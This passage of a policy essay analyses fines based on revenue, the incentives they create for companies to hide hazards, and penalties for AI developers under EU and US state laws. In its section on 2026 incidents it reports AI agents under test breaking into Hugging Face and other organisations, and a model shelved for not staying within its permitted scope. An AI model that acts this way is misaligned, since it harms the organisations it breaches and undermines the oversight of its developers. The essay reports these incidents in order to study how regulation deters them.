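| Amazon | Luxembourg, 2021 | €746 million | $386 billion | 0.2% |
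| Meta | Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | $117 billion | 1.1% |

These are unusually large fines against unusually large companies, and most fines that European regulators impose are much smaller. But a small company's fine can be a larger share of its revenue than Google's was. A €2,000 fine is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a shop with sales of €500,000.

Regulators and courts also reduced or annulled some of the largest fines before the company had to pay. A company that expects this will take the threat of a fine less seriously. The British regulator first proposed to fine British Airways £183 million, about 1.5 per cent of its revenue, for failing to protect customers' data, then cut the fine by 89 per cent after hearing the airline's objections. A Luxembourg court reportedly annulled Amazon's fine in March 2026, nearly five years after the regulator imposed it.

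Fines based on a percentage of revenue suit data protection better than workplace safety in one respect. Such fines work best when a company's gain from a violation grows with its revenue. This tends to be true of companies that sell advertising, because they earn more from misusing personal data the more users they have.

Evidence on how the GDPR affected compliance measures the effect of the law as a whole. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, just after the law took effect, the sites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, for visitors in the EU. The reduction seems to have faded within months. No regulator had yet imposed a large fine under the new law, so the websites were responding to new duties and the threat of penalties. It isn't possible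 to tell from their response whether a maximum fine of 4 per cent of revenue deters more than a maximum of 1 per cent, or more than the fixed €20 million maximum alone.

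## Whether larger fines lead companies to hide hazards

A larger fine gives a company more reason to remove a hazard, but also more reason to keep inspectors from finding it. If companies respond partly by hiding hazards, the chance of a penalty falls as its size rises. Recorded violations and injuries may then fall even if workplaces are no safer.

### How hiding weakens a fine

The owner of the press factory saves $100,000 a year by leaving the guards off and faces a 10 per cent chance of a $500,000 penalty. Suppose he could cut that chance to 5 per cent by moving the unguarded presses to a locked back room, at a cost of $30,000 a year. At the present penalty, this would lower his expected penalty by only $25,000, which is less than the room costs. If the penalty doubles to $1 million, the room lowers his expected penalty by $50,000, so hiding the presses would save him $20,000 a year.

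| | $500,000 penalty | $1 million, presses in view | $1 million, presses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected penalty | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of hiding | None | None | $30,000 |
| Total cost of the violation | $50,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

The penalty doubles, but the owner is half as likely to pay it, so the expected penalty stays at $50,000. With the back room, the violation costs him $80,000 and saves him $100,000, so he does not fit guards. If he had no back room, he would have fitted them once the penalty rose slightly above $1 million.

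The violation still costs him more than the $50,000 it cost before. A larger fine raises the cost of a violation for any company that knows its hazards and weighs only money, because hiding the hazard in the same way would have cost less overall under the smaller fine. Hiding can therefore cancel much of the effect of a larger fine, but it can't make the violation more profitable than it was. Hiding can also make the violation more dangerous, since a visiting safety engineer won't see the presses and the $30,000 doesn't protect anyone.

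Economists who followed Becker had argued that an authority could save on inspections by setting the highest fine an offender could pay. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) added offenders' spending on avoiding capture to the model. Because that spending is also a cost, the highest possible fine may not be the best one.

### When a company would rather not look

The directors of a large company, unlike the owner of a single factory, often don't know what hazards it has. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points to check for leaks at its Texas plants. A company that checks this thoroughly also creates records that a regulator can demand or an unhappy employee can disclose. In the 1990s several American companies, the best known being the brewer Coors, faced significant fines after telling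 regulators about emissions they had discovered themselves.

The law professor Jennifer Arlen analysed this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate it with a company whose employees commit five violations if it does not monitor them. The authorities detect each violation with a chance of one in five. If the company monitors, its employees commit only three violations, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The expected penalties are

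without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*

with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5 × *F*.

Monitoring prevents two violations but raises the company's expected penalty by half, not counting the cost of the monitoring. This is true for a fine of any size, and a larger fine makes the dollar increase larger. If *F* is $1 million, monitoring adds $500,000, and if *F* is $10 million, it adds $5 million.

The result depends on how much monitoring reduces violations and how much it raises the chance of detection. In a second example, monitoring cuts violations from five to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three. The expected penalty falls from *F* to two-thirds of *F*, so a larger fine encourages monitoring. But the incentive is weak, because the company saves only a third of one fine by preventing three violations.

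Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that prevent violations, such as fitting guards on presses, from measures that reveal them, such as auditing which presses lack guards. A large fine encourages a company to fit guards but may discourage it from auditing, and a company with hundreds of plants cannot fit missing guards it does not know about. If the company stops auditing, a larger fine may lead to more violations than a smaller one would, whereas deliberate hiding only reduces the larger fine's deterrent effect.

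### Injuries that never reach the records

Workers' compensation insurance in South Korea covers employees who need more than three days of treatment. Some employers pay injured workers directly and persuade them not to claim, an illegal practice called *gong-sang*. *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2019) gives official figures that suggest the practice is common. In 2014 South Korea's rate of non-fatal injuries was 0.53 per cent, against an average of 2.7 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its rate of work-related deaths was the highest in the group, at 10.8 per 100,000, though that figure seems to include deaths from disease. Countries define injuries differently, but it is hard to believe that South Korea really had a fifth of the average injury rate and the highest death rate.

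Min and colleagues examined 2,210 questions about *gong-sang* posted on Korean advice websites between 2006 and 2017 and answered by labour attorneys. They used a computer to group the words in the posts by topic. The largest topic, at about 60 per cent, was the choice between a private settlement and an insurance claim. Others concerned subcontractors' employees and day labourers, whom employers often press to settle. The posts show what worries injured workers, but they can't be used to estimate how many settle privately.

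Migrant workers' injuries are probably even less likely to be recorded. Lee and Cho (2019), in *Prohibition on Changing Workplaces and Fatal Occupational Injuries among Chinese Migrant Workers*, cite a Korean research institute's estimate that more than 70 per cent of injured migrants filed no claim. If so, the true number of injuries is more than three times the number of claims. Employers did not hide all of the unclaimed injuries, as some workers may not have claimed because they did not know about the insurance or feared deportation.

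This evidence shows that many injuries go unrecorded, but neither study tests whether larger penalties make the problem worse. Min and colleagues write that employers' motives for *gong-sang* include avoiding penalties, higher insurance premiums and, for builders, restrictions on bidding for government projects. The last two would give an employer a reason to settle privately even if there were no fine.

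### Paper, contractors and subsidiaries

A company can also leave a hazard visible and try to shift the penalty to someone else or avoid it. When a South Korean law made executives liable to prison in 2022, some companies immediately began preparing their defence. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quoted a safety manager at a building site who said that only the paperwork headquarters demanded had increased. Prosecutors must show that an executive's neglect caused the death, and lawyers were concentrating on that causal link. The article relies on a few unnamed sources from about a month after the law took effect, so it is weak evidence of what companies did later.

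Revenue-based penalties worsen the problem of companies moving dangerous work to contractors. Suppose that a builder with £1 billion in revenue and its roofing contractor with £1 million would each face a 5 per cent chance of a penalty for the same unsafe job. With a fixed penalty of £100,000, the expected penalty is £5,000 whichever company does the work. With a penalty of 1 per cent of revenue, it is £500,000 for the builder and £500 for the roofer. The builder can therefore save nearly £500,000 in expected penalties by hiring the roofer, without making the job safer. The roofer may also have less money for harnesses, and experience in Korea suggests that it may have more power to make injured workers settle quietly.

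A company can get a similar result by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary with little revenue and few assets. In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Finance*, the economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent compared with others. The increase seems to have come from lower spending on pollution control, not from higher production. Although the decision concerned clean-up costs rather than fines, the finding suggests that parents spend less on preventing harm when they expect to pay for less of it.

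Basing fines on the whole group's revenue, or holding the main contractor responsible, makes it less useful to shift hazardous work to a subsidiary or contractor. But it also raises the penalty that the parent or main contractor would avoid by hiding a hazard.

### Discounts for companies that report themselves

One remedy is to reduce the fine for companies that report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. If the fine is $500,000 and the chance of paying it is 10 per cent, a company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $50,000. If the authority offers to settle for $50,000, or slightly less, the company will report. The violation costs the company as much as before, so deterrence is unchanged, but inspectors no longer need to look for the companies that report.

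Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a company gains by reporting only if the share of the fine that the authority waives is greater than the company's chance of escaping detection. If the chance of a penalty is 10 per cent, the authority must waive more than 90 per cent of the fine. The size of the fine doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling it doubles both the discounted fine and the expected penalty. With a penalty of $158 million, or 1 per cent of US Steel's revenue, and a 75 per cent discount, the company would pay $39.5 million if it reported and an average of $15.8 million if it didn't.

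In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders already know what they have done. A company that has to search for its violations needs a further reason to look, so Arlen and Kraakman would set high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. In their first example, the fine is $10 million and monitoring costs $1 million. A company that doesn't monitor expects to pay $10 million, while one that does expects to pay 1.5 times the fine plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring is therefore cheaper only if the fine for companies that monitor is below $6 million. Officials then have to judge whether the monitoring is real, which encourages companies to produce more documents meant to withstand scrutiny. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will make mistakes but think even a poorly defined duty to monitor will lead to some monitoring.

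The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered such a discount since 1995. Its fines combine the money the company gained from the violation with an extra amount based on how serious the violation was. If the company promptly reports and corrects the violation, the agency waives all of the extra amount if the company found the violation through regular audits, and 75 per cent of it if the company found it some other way. The discount excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

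Companies have used the policy mostly to disclose minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared cases from 1994 to 1999 and found that 91.5 per cent of the violations companies disclosed concerned reporting or record-keeping, against 17 per cent of those in the agency's ordinary cases. The average fine for disclosed violations was $5,674 before any discount, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases. The telephone company GTE disclosed that it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The agency waived $2.38 million and charged $52,264, a discount of about 98 per cent. The discount for an unlawful emission would be smaller, because an emission usually saves a company more money than a missing form. An emission may also lead to a private lawsuit.

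Pfaff and Sanchirico raise the possibility that some companies confess to small violations to draw attention away from large ones. More encouragingly, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) later found that companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also scrutinised these companies less, which the improvement seems to have justified. An earlier version of the paper (Toffel and Short, 2008) found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities that already had clean records. The companies chose to come forward, so some may have been improving anyway. A discount that works for careful companies may also do little to sway those most likely to hide a serious hazard.

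Studies also disagree about whether inspections encourage disclosure. In other work on the same policy, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 that the authorities had caught, and found no such effect. That comparison may hide an effect, because the companies that the authorities caught had probably faced many inspections.

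### Penalties for concealment and rewards for informants

American law already punishes some concealment separately. As Kaplow and Shavell note, failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release. DuPont's 2005 settlement over C8 concerned a similar duty to report.

In the press factory, the locked room saves the owner $50,000 in expected penalties and costs $30,000, so he gains $20,000 by hiding the presses. If he also faces the same 5 per cent chance of an extra penalty for concealment, that penalty must exceed $400,000 to outweigh the gain. If the main penalty were $10 million, he would gain $470,000 by hiding the presses, and the extra penalty would have to exceed $9.4 million. A fixed penalty for concealment therefore becomes too small to deter it as the main penalty grows. If lawmakers tie fines for hazards to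 revenue, they need to tie fines for concealment to revenue too.

Rewards for informants can raise *p* directly, because machine operators know about a locked room even if inspectors don't. If an informant receives 10 per cent of the penalty, doubling a $500,000 penalty raises the reward from $50,000 to $100,000, so a larger fine could make detection more likely. The owner might try to pay operators to keep quiet, but if there are twenty, he would have to pay all of them. The United States has offered rewards for information on insider trading and fraud against the government, and the law South Korea's Assembly passed in October includes rewards for information on safety violations. Even with a reward, a worker whose right to stay in the country depends on his employer may keep quiet.

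Companies can avoid both concealment penalties and the leaks encouraged by rewards for employees who report hazards by not looking for hazards. A company that never audits its plants has no findings for an employee to leak or for managers to conceal. Arlen and Kraakman list rewards among the ways a company's own findings reach the authorities, and that risk makes the company reluctant to look. Both measures therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor or a reduced fine for companies that monitor.

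### Where a revenue-based penalty could backfire

The risk that a large company hides hazards is greatest when inspectors seldom visit and only the company's own tests would reveal the hazards, as with a chemical that harms workers slowly. A penalty of 1 per cent of revenue then makes each discovery very expensive, and a small discount for reporting does not help. The risk is smaller for hazards that anyone can see. South Korea's penalty on operating profit applies only after three deaths, which are hard to hide, although a company would still have reason to hide the safety violation that led to them.

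If larger fines lead employers to stop reporting injuries, recorded injuries should fall relative to deaths. In Britain, employers reported about 535 injuries for each death in the year to March 2015, 505 in the following year and 471 in the year to March 2019. This is weak evidence of hiding, because the ratio was already falling at least as fast before fines rose in February 2016. The ratio also varies a good deal by chance because there are so few deaths each year.

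The ratio can mislead in other ways. Lee and Cho found that deaths made up a larger share of accepted injury claims among Chinese migrants, who normally cannot change employers, than among ethnic Koreans from China, who can. The difference was 1.8-fold in one of their models but not significant in another. It could be because workers who cannot leave have more dangerous jobs, or because they claim less often for minor injuries.

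A better test would compare employers' reports with a source they do not control. Britain's Health and Safety Executive estimates from a household survey that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they should. If larger fines lead companies to hide injuries, the share reported should have fallen after 2016, and fallen most at companies with revenue above £50 million, whose median fine rose fifteenfold. To test this, the survey would need to record who employed each injured person. In South Korea, the national health insurance often pays for injuries that employers settle privately, so researchers could look for workers whose hospital records show a crushed hand or a fall from a height but who never filed a compensation claim.

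Neither source would show whether a company had stopped looking for hazards before they hurt anyone. To detect this, researchers would need to know how many internal safety audits companies carry out, and whether random inspections find more hazards that those audits missed. If companies carried out fewer audits after fines rose, that would be a warning years before any change in deaths.

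## Revenue-based penalties for AI developers

Large fines are most likely to backfire when a company learns of a danger only from its own tests, as developers of the most advanced AI models often do. A serious accident could also cost far more than the developer owns. The European Union has nevertheless tied its penalties for AI developers to revenue, while three American states have chosen fixed sums.

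### Percentages in Europe and fixed sums in America

Article 101 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to fine developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any developer with revenue above €500 million. The Commission must first find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

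A developer that gives the Commission misleading information, or refuses it access to a model, faces the same maximum penalty as one that creates a hazard, and that maximum rises with the company's revenue.

The maximum fine for practices that the Act bans outright is 7 per cent of revenue or €35 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. The bans cover social scoring and, with a few exceptions, emotion recognition at work, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. An employer that scans workers' faces to detect emotions risks a fine of more than twice the percentage of revenue that a developer risks by failing to assess whether its model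 could cause a disaster.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer owes up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the required safety documents, makes false statements about safety, doesn't report a serious incident or breaks its own published safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The penalty doesn't scale with revenue, but it applies only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

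New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of revenue or €15 million | Fines possible since August 2026 |
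| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of revenue or €35 million | First bans in February 2025 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

SB 53 is meant to reduce "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A $1 million penalty is a thousandth of that damage threshold. Divided among 50 deaths, it is $20,000 per death, close to the $16,550 that OSHA can charge for one serious violation. The comparison is loose because the California penalty is for breaking safety rules, not for the deaths, and the attorney general could find several violations behind one disaster.

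Lawmakers considered larger penalties. SB 53's maximum was originally $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

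A penalty based on computing cost wouldn't depend on last year's sales, so it could be large even for a developer with no revenue. Computing cost also probably tracks danger better than revenue does, since models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so the penalty for an equally dangerous model would shrink over time.

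### No fines so far

No authority appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, about safety and security, went to companies that included some of the most advanced developers. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such requests come before any formal proceedings and do not mean that a company broke the law.

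### What the maximums mean for OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither company has published audited accounts for 2026, so news reports usually give the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $5 billion in one month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it sold far less than that in the previous year.

OpenAI's run rate was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Less than seven weeks earlier, The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion. So fast a rise is hard to believe, and the two reports may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's run rate was widely reported to have grown from about $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Reuters,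 citing a single unnamed source, put it above $65 billion in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

A revenue-based fine is calculated from revenue over a financial year. If the run rates above are year-end figures and each company's rose in a straight line during 2025, its revenue for that year was the average of its starting and ending run rates, or about $13 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion for Anthropic. These are estimates, not reported sales.

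| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated revenue, 2025 | $13 billion | $5 billion |
| Run rate in 2026, from unnamed sources | $70 billion | $65 billion |
| 3% of 2025 revenue | $390 million | $150 million |
| 3% of 2026 run rate | $2.1 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Maximum on 2025 revenue, as share of run rate | 0.56% | 0.23% |
| $1 million as share of run rate | 0.0014% | 0.0015% |

Last year's revenue is a poor measure of the size of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The legal maximum is 3 per cent of the previous year's revenue, so if the Commission fined Anthropic in late 2026, the fine could be no more than about a quarter of 1 per cent of the company's current sales. This gap would disappear if growth stopped, and a company whose sales had collapsed could owe much more than 3 per cent of its current revenue.

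EU competition law uses similar wording and normally counts revenue from the year before the decision, not the year before the violation. If the Commission reads Article 101 of the AI Act the same way, a fine imposed in 2027 for a violation in 2026 would depend on 2026 revenue, and a slower decision would raise the maximum fine for a developer whose revenue is growing. The lag in the revenue figure therefore matters most when the Commission acts quickly, which is also when a fine is most likely to change what the developer does next.

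The American threshold is also based on the previous year's revenue, so a developer with $400 million in revenue in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would face no penalty under the state laws until 2028.

Basing penalties on profit instead of revenue would be worse. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2025 by most accounts, so a penalty of 5 per cent of its operating profit would be zero. South Korea sets a separate ceiling of 3 billion won, or roughly $2 million, for companies with little or no profit. A developer can also avoid making a profit by spending everything it earns on training, so spending more on a more powerful model would reduce its penalty.

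The fixed penalties are very small relative to OpenAI's revenue. At a run rate of $70 billion, a $1 million penalty is about 0.001 per cent of its yearly sales, less than twice the share that OSHA proposed to fine US Steel after the Clairton explosion. Even the $10 million that California first considered would have been 0.014 per cent.

The EU percentage has a different problem when a developer belongs to a large group, because the maximum fine can depend mostly on revenue that has little to do with how dangerous the developer's models are. Under the interpretation in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, Article 101 covers the revenue of the whole group. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, around thirty times OpenAI's.

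### What a developer gains by releasing early

Whether any of these sums could deter depends on what the developer saves by a violation. For an AI company, the largest saving may be time. Suppose that a developer can finish a required safety test before it releases a new model, or release the model at once and skip the test. To work out the gain from skipping it, assume that:

- the developer's run rate is $70 billion;
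- the new model will raise sales by 20 per cent, or $14 billion a year;
- the developer keeps half of the extra sales after paying for the computers that run the model;
- the test would take two months;
- the developer loses two months of those extra sales for good, and nothing else.

The model then earns $7 billion a year, or about $1.17 billion every two months. The table gives the longest delay that each penalty would make worthwhile for a developer that cares only about money.

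| Penalty | If it is certain | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |
| $390 million (3% of 2025 revenue) | 20 days | 4 days |
| $2.1 billion (3% of run rate) | 110 days | 22 days |

If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $5.8 billion to justify a two-month test. That is 8.3 per cent of the run rate but 45 per cent of OpenAI's estimated revenue for 2025. Three per cent is only the legal maximum, and Europe's best-known data protection fines were far below the maximums that applied to them.

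The estimated gain of $1.17 billion depends heavily on its assumptions. If the new model raised sales by only 5 per cent, releasing it two months early would be worth about $290 million, and a $390 million fine would be enough to deter the developer if it were certain to be imposed. If the developer was already short of computers to serve its customers, an early release might earn it almost nothing. But if an early release won business customers who stayed for years, the gain could be several times larger.

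### When the harm is larger than the developer

Suppose that an untested model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people, and that testing would remove the danger. At $10 million per life, the accident would cause $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Waiting two months for the test costs the developer $1.17 billion, so the test is well worth doing.

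The developer may still release early because it is judgment-proof. If it could pay victims at most $100 billion, it expects to pay only 1 per cent of that, or $1 billion. Adding a 20 per cent chance of a $390 million fine raises the expected total to $1.08 billion, which is still less than the developer gains by releasing early. If the fine is $2.1 billion instead, the expected total is $1.42 billion, which is more than the gain, so the developer waits.

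A fine far smaller than the harm can therefore change the decision, though here it does so only if the Commission counts current revenue. But the fine works in this example because the developer already had $1 billion at stake. If the developer had $30 billion to lose, it would expect to pay victims $300 million, and even the larger fine would raise the total to only $720 million.

The lower figure may be more accurate. Investors might value OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026), but that valuation is a guess about future profits, and little of it would be left to pay anyone after an accident of this size.

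### Penalties and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

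Both companies then gave up training time. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped some outside tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September. It also shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

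The size of the available penalties probably explains little of this. The Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August, after the break-ins. SB 53 was in force, but most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the break-ins may not have counted. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody is injured. California could also penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but only by up to $1 million per violation. On the assumptions above, if shelving the October model cost OpenAI two months of extra sales, the company gave up about three times the largest fine the Commission could have imposed.

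Other motives were stronger or at least as plausible:

- **Investors.** OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A fall of 1 per cent would have cost its owners $14 billion, 36 times the maximum EU fine.
- **Customers.** A business has good reason not to buy an agent that ignores its instructions, so the shelved model may simply have been a poor product.
- **Lawsuits and prosecution.** Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, and victims can sue.
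- **Stricter laws.** Senators introduced a bill with daily penalties in September, and a developer that seemed careless would have made it easier to pass.
- **Fear of an accident.** The people who run these companies have said for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, and some of them may have acted on that belief.

An official confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can bind the company to an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. The inquiry therefore threatened years of supervision more than an immediate fine. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the inquiry began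 before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

Meta also delayed a model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This could be general deterrence, since Meta had watched two competitors get into trouble. Meta may instead have learned from those competitors' mistakes, or the model may have been late anyway.

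These events are a weak test of penalties because they involve a few companies over a few months, with no comparison group that faced larger fines, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. They suggest that developers will sometimes accept large losses even without a large fine. But OpenAI's second pause followed new incidents, so the events don't show that accepting such losses made AI development safe enough.

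### Higher percentages and newer figures

Lawmakers could deal with the lag more simply by counting sales in the latest twelve months than by raising the percentage. A rate high enough for Anthropic in 2026 would be ruinous for a company that had stopped growing. If OpenAI's run rate rose from $20 billion in December 2025 to $40 billion in mid-August and $70 billion at the end of September, it sold roughly $30 billion in the twelve months to September. A maximum penalty of 3 per cent of those sales would be about $900 million, more than twice the figure based on 2025.

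Another option is to charge penalties by the day. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill by US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner that would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation would cost up to $91 million, or 0.13 per cent of $70 billion. That is about ninety times California's maximum, and the developer could reduce the penalty by fixing the problem quickly. But the penalty for a short violation would still be small. A developer that skipped a test and released its model two months early might owe $15 million for a gain of $1.17 billion.

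Each of these changes would also give developers more reason not to look for their own violations, so a larger maximum penalty is safer when developers that report themselves get a large discount.

### Checks before a model is released

An authority that can stop a release doesn't need to calculate a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission has warned OpenAI and others that bans are possible, according to the Austrian tabloid Heute (*EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen*, 2026).

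If a fifth of the developer's extra sales would be in Europe, a two-month European ban on the new model would cost it about $230 million, less than the maximum fine on OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But the developer cannot accept this loss and carry on as before, because the ban can last until it has fixed the problem. A ban can also deter a developer with no profit and few assets, and its cost rises with the developer's current sales.

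The main weakness of a power over releases is that it would not have stopped the July break-ins, because the company was still testing the agents in-house. An authority may also wrongly hold back a useful model, and may hesitate to use the power if it expects criticism for such mistakes.

Outside audits can examine what happens before release. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, the first such rule in the United States. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, may have no financial interest in the developer, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days. Because the audit is mandatory, a developer cannot avoid unfavorable findings by choosing not to commission one.

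The penalty for skipping the audit is small, though. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer that cared only about money would skip it and pay the penalty of $1 million for the first year and $3 million for each later year. Bad publicity might deter developers from doing this. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, so they may well intend to comply, or they may have judged that the law would cost them little.

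Auditors will also check developers mainly against the developers' own frameworks, so a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made strict promises. Qualified auditors are scarce, and those who know the most about AI safety may have worked for the developers or hope to.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance makes developers pay every year for the risk of a rare disaster. If a developer had to insure itself for $50 billion against an accident with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the premium would be at least $500 million a year. If better testing halved the risk, and the insurer could verify this, the developer would save $250 million a year without anyone having to catch it breaking a rule.

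Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could make AI developers safer, but only if the law is carefully designed. The insurer has to monitor its customers closely, because insurance can make them careless. Insurers that compete for customers may charge too little for risk or accept superficial safety checks. Trout would therefore require cover only for catastrophes and encourage the main developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on good safety. Trout would also stop developers from insuring themselves through wholly owned subsidiaries.

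Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The hardest part of the proposal is setting the premium, because an AI insurer would have no past catastrophes to learn from, whereas car insurers have data on millions of accidents. An estimated risk of 1 per cent could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even a $50 billion policy would cover only a twentieth of the trillion-dollar accident, and the insurer would have little reason to care about losses above the policy's limit.

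### Taxes

A government can collect a tax without proving a violation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that a tax on AI could discourage harmful activity, share gains and costs more fairly, and pay for oversight. Tax offices already know how to audit companies, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while other laws often need 60 votes in the Senate.

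A tax on revenue is flawed as a deterrent because careful and careless developers with the same sales would pay the same. It would work better if the rate depended on something that makes a model dangerous, but Faivre and Cen warn that the harmful activity can be hard to measure and that companies may move it abroad. Electricity use, for example, is easy to measure, but it is better for estimating strain on the local grid than for predicting whether an agent will break into another company's computers.

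A tax on AI developers' revenue could deter more violations by paying for inspectors. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the reported annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise $135 million a year, enough to hire several hundred well-paid inspectors. They would increase the chance that a violation is penalised, even if the penalties stayed the same size.

### Private certification in place of some lawsuits

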